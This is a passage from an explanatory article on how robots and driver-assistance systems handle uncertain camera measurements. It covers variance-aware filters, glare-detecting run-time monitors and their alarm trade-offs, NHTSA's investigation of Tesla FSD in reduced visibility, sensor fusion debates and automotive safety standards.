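| Five simulated | 0.140 m | 0.141 m | 0.126 m |
| Seven real | 0.172 m | 0.179 m | 0.146 m |

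Predicting the variance brought no gain by itself. In the real flights, the drone stayed 3.3 m from the pole, so its measurements probably varied little in quality, and a well-chosen constant variance was close to correct. The gain came from using the predicted variances to choose between insulators, which a single constant does not allow.

Jantos and colleagues also simulated flights around household objects, including a mug whose orientation is ambiguous when its handle is out of sight. Using predicted variance and leaving out the most uncertain measurements reduced the average position error from 0.425 m to 0.311 m, and the orientation error from 25.5° to 11.7°. The fixed-variance filter did not leave out uncertain measurements, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from using predicted variance in the filter. In one of the five flights, the position error increased.

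In a simulation by Russell and Reale, much of the benefit of predicting uncertainty came from predicting the correlations between errors. A network estimated an object's position in three dimensions, and a filter calculated its speed from these estimates. With a fixed covariance matrix, the mean speed error was 2.00 mm/s. Predicting a separate variance for each direction reduced it to 1.87 mm/s, and also predicting the correlations between directions reduced it to 1.36 mm/s. The errors are correlated because, when an object is off to one side, overestimating its distance also places it too far to that side.

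Changing the colours of the images in a way the network had not seen in training raised the error with predicted aleatoric uncertainty from 1.36 to 1.87 mm/s. Adding an estimate of epistemic uncertainty reduced it to 1.56 mm/s. A filter needs the total variance of a measurement, whichever kind of uncertainty it comes from.

### A robot arm with a blocked view

The difference between fixed and varying uncertainty was larger when the view was repeatedly blocked. Limoyo, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Heteroscedastic Uncertainty for Robust Generative Latent Dynamics*, had a real robot arm move to a position shown in a picture, using only images from a fixed camera. Their network compresses each image to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the image from them. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error indicates how far to trust the measurement.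 The filter divides its normal measurement variance by

α = log(1 + average error in training / error for this image)

α is 0.69 for an image with the average error and 0.095 for one with ten times that error. The variance for the second image is therefore about seven times as large, and the filter gives more weight to its own prediction of the movement.

The researchers added artificial obstructions to the images, varying their number and duration. They ran six trials with different starting positions and repeated each setting five times. In every case, the arm followed its target more closely with the varying uncertainty. With constant uncertainty, the obstructions made it move erratically.

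The training images contained no obstructions, so the method mainly detects unfamiliar images. If an obstruction had been common in training, it might be easy to reconstruct, and the filter would then rely on an image with little information about the arm. Limoyo and colleagues also note that a badly reconstructed image may still be useful.

### Planning with either kind of noise

Knowing the variance can also help when it is constant. Suppose a car aims for the middle of a gap with 0.5 m to spare on each side. If the error in its sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the car touches one side about 1% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, this rises to about 32%. A planner that uses only the expected position would treat the two cases the same.

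In *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, Sharma and Precup (2026) tested planners under both kinds of noise, using a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. They added Gaussian noise to the readings of the cart's and pole's movements. Its standard deviation was either constant, at 0.025 or 0.05, or rose from 0 to 0.05 as the cart moved further from the centre or the movements became faster. One planner used the predicted mean and variance of the next state to calculate the expected result of each action. An otherwise identical planner ignored the variance.

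The planner that used the variance did best under both kinds of noise, and its lead grew as the constant noise increased. The other planner and two standard methods that do not plan with a model got clearly worse. Sharma and Precup did not test a planner that assumes a constant variance when the noise varies, so the experiment shows that using a variance helps, but not whether letting it change helps more. They also added the noise directly to a few readings. Errors from a camera in glare would be harder to plan for, since they persist from one frame to the next and the network may not predict their size correctly.

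## Detecting impaired cameras in cars on the road

A car must detect glare in a camera frame before it can give that frame less weight. Manufacturers can't specify the error from glare in a data sheet, because it depends on the sun's position and what is in front of the lens. Cars therefore need run-time monitors, programs that check during the drive whether the perception system is still reliable. If a monitor raises an alarm, the car can slow down, rely on another sensor or ask the driver to take over.

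### How run-time monitors work

The simplest monitors measure image quality, for example by counting saturated pixels. They can also check the darkest pixels, because most road scenes contain some deep shadow, such as the gap under the car ahead. In the example camera, stray light that adds 10,000 electrons to every pixel raises all readings by 1,000 grey levels. An image with no reading below that level probably contains stray light or fog, although a sunlit snowfield could look similar. A patch that stays the same while the car moves is probably dirt on the lens or windscreen, although a cloudless sky also hardly changes.

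Image quality is only loosely related to the error in the estimated distance. The sun in an upper corner may saturate thousands of pixels while the car ahead remains clearly visible. The network's predicted standard error, σ, is a more direct estimate of the distance error, and a monitor could raise an alarm whenever σ exceeds 1 m. However, it would miss any kind of glare for which the network wrongly predicts a σ of 0.2 m.

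Out-of-distribution tests look for such unfamiliar images. One common test records the values *v* in a layer of the network for all the training images and calculates their mean *m* and covariance matrix *C*. For a new image, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance:

*D*² = (*v* − *m*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*v* − *m*)

The Mahalanobis distance *D* measures how many standard deviations the new values are from the mean, allowing for correlations between them. If the layer has 100 values and they are Gaussian, *D*² averages 100 for familiar images, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a result of 200 is a clear sign of an unfamiliar image. The reconstruction error that Limoyo and colleagues used for their robot arm also detects unfamiliar inputs. But neither test measures how much information an image is missing. If the training data contained thousands of glare frames, a new one may pass even though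 the car ahead is invisible. An image of a lorry with an unusual painting on its back may fail even though the lorry's distance is easy to measure.

Cross-checks compare the camera's estimate with another source. If the camera and radar distances differ by more than their standard errors can explain, at least one of them is wrong. A car without radar can compare each distance with the one predicted from earlier frames, or check whether the camera detects a road sign that the map shows. A second camera facing the same way is a weaker check because sun glare can affect both.

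### Missed alarms, false alarms and warning time

A monitor usually reduces its evidence to one score and raises an alarm when that score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the score is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in clear frames and 3 in glare. These illustrative results are for a monitor that checks each frame separately, at thirty frames a second.

| Threshold | Glare frames missed | False alarms per hour of clear driving |
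|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7,200 |
| 3 | 50% | 146 |
| 4.5 | 93% | 0.4 |

None of these thresholds is usable. If the scores of successive frames were independent, a monitor that averaged the score over ten frames, with a threshold of 1.5, would miss about one in a million groups of glare frames and give a false alarm about once in 90 hours. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a real monitor may need to average over several seconds to be as accurate, and a car at 108 km/h travels 90 m in three seconds.

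Even a low rate of false alarms can make most alarms false, because dangerous conditions are rare. Suppose a car encounters dangerous glare once every 100 hours of driving. If its monitor detects 90% of these cases and gives one false alarm every ten hours, only about one alarm in twelve is genuine, and drivers may learn to ignore them all.

A correct alarm can also come too late. In the next table, a car travels at 108 km/h towards a stationary obstacle that the camera has missed. The driver brakes at 7 m/s², starting 2.5 seconds after the alarm.

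| Alarm before the car would reach the obstacle | Distance left when braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 75 m | The car stops in time |
| 4 s | 45 m | 59 km/h |
| 3 s | 15 m | 95 km/h |
| 2 s | None | 108 km/h |

If the car brakes automatically half a second after the alarm, 3 seconds of warning is enough. But then every false alarm makes the car brake, which can cause a rear-end collision.

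### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Since 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating how Tesla's cars deal with impaired cameras. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and be ready to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a run-time monitor, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system.

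NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened the case as a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024. It lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected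 it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This doesn't mean it would have prevented those three, and it implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six.

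On the day it closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, including newer models. Such an analysis typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The defect alleged in 2024 was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, which NHTSA narrowed in 2026 to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. NHTSA was also concerned about the updated monitor, although it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

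### The information request of July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, defines reduced visibility as circumstances the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne particles or light sources, that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. According to a footnote, exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. Changing the exposure can prevent saturation but cannot restore contrast lost to stray light, so glare can still meet the definition after the camera has adjusted.

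The definition is based on how a condition affects the system rather than on visibility in metres. This suits a defect investigation, since the same sunlight may disable one camera but not another. It also makes such conditions hard to count, because weather records do not show when a camera failed to classify an object.

Many of NHTSA's requests concern the trade-offs described above. The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction, alert the driver and disengage. It requested counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the monitor, and the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust. It also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had caused more missed detections.

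In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and any safety tests. A silent yellow alert is less annoying when it is false, but a driver who is looking away may not notice it.

Tesla had earlier given NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considered it particularly relevant to changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asked for related emails, test records and safety assessments. The title suggests that radar had helped in some cases, but without seeing the document's contents, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell how many there were or how serious they were.

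NHTSA also listed fifteen public statements and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe such statements have less reason to watch for glare themselves. NHTSA noted that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

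Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash and modifications to the system. As of early December 2026, the case appears to still be open, with no recall and no public reply from Tesla. Tesla may have replied privately, since companies can ask for their submissions to be kept confidential. InsideEVs reported that Tesla requested this for its entire submission in an earlier investigation of Autopilot.

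Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes for a version of Tesla's software that reached its first customers in November. According to the notes, this version handles speed better in bad weather but monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving profiles. Drivers who pay less attention would need earlier warnings.

### What the crash data can show

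The nine crashes show that the monitor can fail on real roads, but not how often it fails. A timely warning usually prevents a crash, so no crash report is produced. Calculating a miss rate would require counting those successful warnings too.

Calculating a crash rate requires knowing the distance driven under the same conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that the nine crashes happened over a billion miles of driving with FSD. If 1% of those miles had reduced visibility, there was one such crash per 1.1 million miles in those conditions. If the share was 0.1%, there was one per 110,000 miles. Even if the distance were known exactly, the rate would be uncertain because of chance, since a count of nine is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 4 to 17.

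NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model since July 2024. These figures would help compare FSD with manual driving overall, but NHTSA did not ask Tesla to separate mileage in clear weather from mileage in glare, and the fatal crash happened before July 2024. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

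Tesla's published safety figures cannot fill the gap. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. These averages may hide a problem in glare, just as marginal coverage hides poor intervals. If the crash rate were twenty times as high in 1% of the miles, the average rate would be only 19% higher. Drivers may also switch FSD off in difficult conditions, which would make its average look better.

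Further crash reports have the same limits. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe federal records so redacted that it is unclear how much the public can learn from them. A report that a system was engaged does not show that it caused the crash, or that poor visibility played any part. The data also do not show whether human drivers, who also crash when they cannot see, would have done better in the same glare.

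### What direct photon counting can do

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a breakthrough called direct photon counting, which eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The method is meant to give the network raw sensor data instead of a processed picture. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for a technical description, test results, identification of the cars and software versions that use the method, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

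Raw data can help a lot in mild glare. In the earlier example of a camera that spreads its range evenly over 8 bits, the typical rounding error is about 240 electrons, more than the 200-electron difference between the car and the road.

| Stray light (electrons) | Difference ÷ noise, 8-bit picture | Difference ÷ noise, raw data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Raw data make the outline of the car clear with 2,000 electrons of stray light but barely help with 50,000, because most of the remaining noise then comes from the stray light itself. The gain in mild glare would probably be smaller in practice, since many cameras use finer steps for dark areas than this simple one does. Raw data also cannot recover anything from a saturated pixel. Tesla's claim is therefore plausible for glare where image processing is the main limit, but it cannot be true of all glare.

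### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Musk argues that additional sensors can make a car less safe. In August 2025, he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, 2025). He had earlier said that cameras had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, and that people drive with eyes and a brain (Jalopnik, *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*). He also cited cost in the April 2025 call, estimating that a Tesla costs perhaps a quarter as much as a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company that combines cameras, radar and lidar (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025).

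When a camera and a radar disagree, the car should in principle give more weight to the sensor with the smaller error variance under the current conditions. If the weights are fixed, a camera in glare can make the combined estimate worse than the radar's alone. A car with radar still needs to detect glare, but detection is easier because a large disagreement between the sensors is itself a warning. A camera-only car lacks this warning, although its camera is still subject to the same error.

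When a car cannot tell which sensor is wrong, it can plan for the nearer of the two distances. It will then sometimes brake unnecessarily, because radar also picks up echoes from bridges and overhead signs. This is probably the best practical argument for Tesla's decision to remove radar, since frequent false braking is dangerous too. How often it happens depends on the radar and the software, and newer radars separate objects better than those Tesla removed.

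The argument for using several sensors is that they fail under different conditions. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* describes the lack of redundancy as the main objection to Tesla's approach. Dense fog can disturb lidar, so Jalopnik goes too far in writing that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. Radar is much less sensitive to fog, and sunlight in the camera's lens does not affect it. Uber's chief executive has put the price of a solid-state lidar at $500, according to Teslarati, but conceded that he might be wrong about the best combination of sensors.

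Evidence from the road does not settle the dispute. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* cites a Washington Post investigation in which former employees, test drivers, safety officials and others described more crashes and near misses after Tesla dropped radar. These people had direct knowledge, but their accounts do not include crash rates per mile. Musk gave the example that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways, but Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing them on highways in Phoenix since 2024. Comparing the two companies' crash records would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because their software, routes and supervision also differ. A fair test would run the same driving software with and without radar in the same glare and fog, and count both missed obstacles and false braking. NHTSA asked Tesla for any such comparisons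 from around the time it removed radar in 2021.

### Safety standards and regulation

The car industry's standards divide these hazards by cause. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. A broken amplifier that raises the camera's dark noise from 3 electrons to 300 is a fault under this standard. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well people could control the hazard. The rating determines how strict development and testing must be.

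A low sun can impair a camera that has no fault. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards. In its terms, the low sun is a triggering condition because it exposes a weakness in a system that works as designed. Engineers have to identify such conditions, reduce the risk from the known ones and test for unknown ones. The standard also requires a convincing argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is difficult for rare combinations such as glare on a wet road behind a white lorry.

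The division between ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, does not match the one between input-independent and input-dependent uncertainty. Normal read noise is constant but is not a fault, so a hazard from too much noise in a dim scene belongs under ISO 21448. A broken windscreen heater that lets the glass mist over is a fault under ISO 26262, although the resulting error depends on the scene. A monitor needs analysis under both standards because its hardware can break and its algorithm can miss a type of glare.

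ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It addresses topics that the older standards cover only briefly, such as whether the training data represent road conditions and how to check a model after release. For the example camera, this means showing that the training and test sets contain enough images with glare, and watching for new kinds of glare once the cars are in use.

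These ISO documents are not laws, but regulators can set similar requirements. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to have strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the sensors' range, for example by slowing the car or handing control to the driver. After a request to take over, the car normally has to keep driving safely for at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. At 108 km/h, it travels 300 m in that time, far more than the last-moment alerts in the Tesla crashes allowed. The regulation applies to systems that drive without constant supervision, so it does not cover FSD (Supervised). UN Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, leaves the driver responsible and requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement.

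The United States does not apply these UN regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it suspects a defect. Under this system, some risks become visible only after the cars are on the road, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). China's mandatory standard for more highly automated cars, published in July 2026, includes tests by independent organisations and takes effect in July 2027. At least twelve EU countries already allow Tesla's supervised system, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026), and Musk said in December that he hoped for EU-wide approval within the month.
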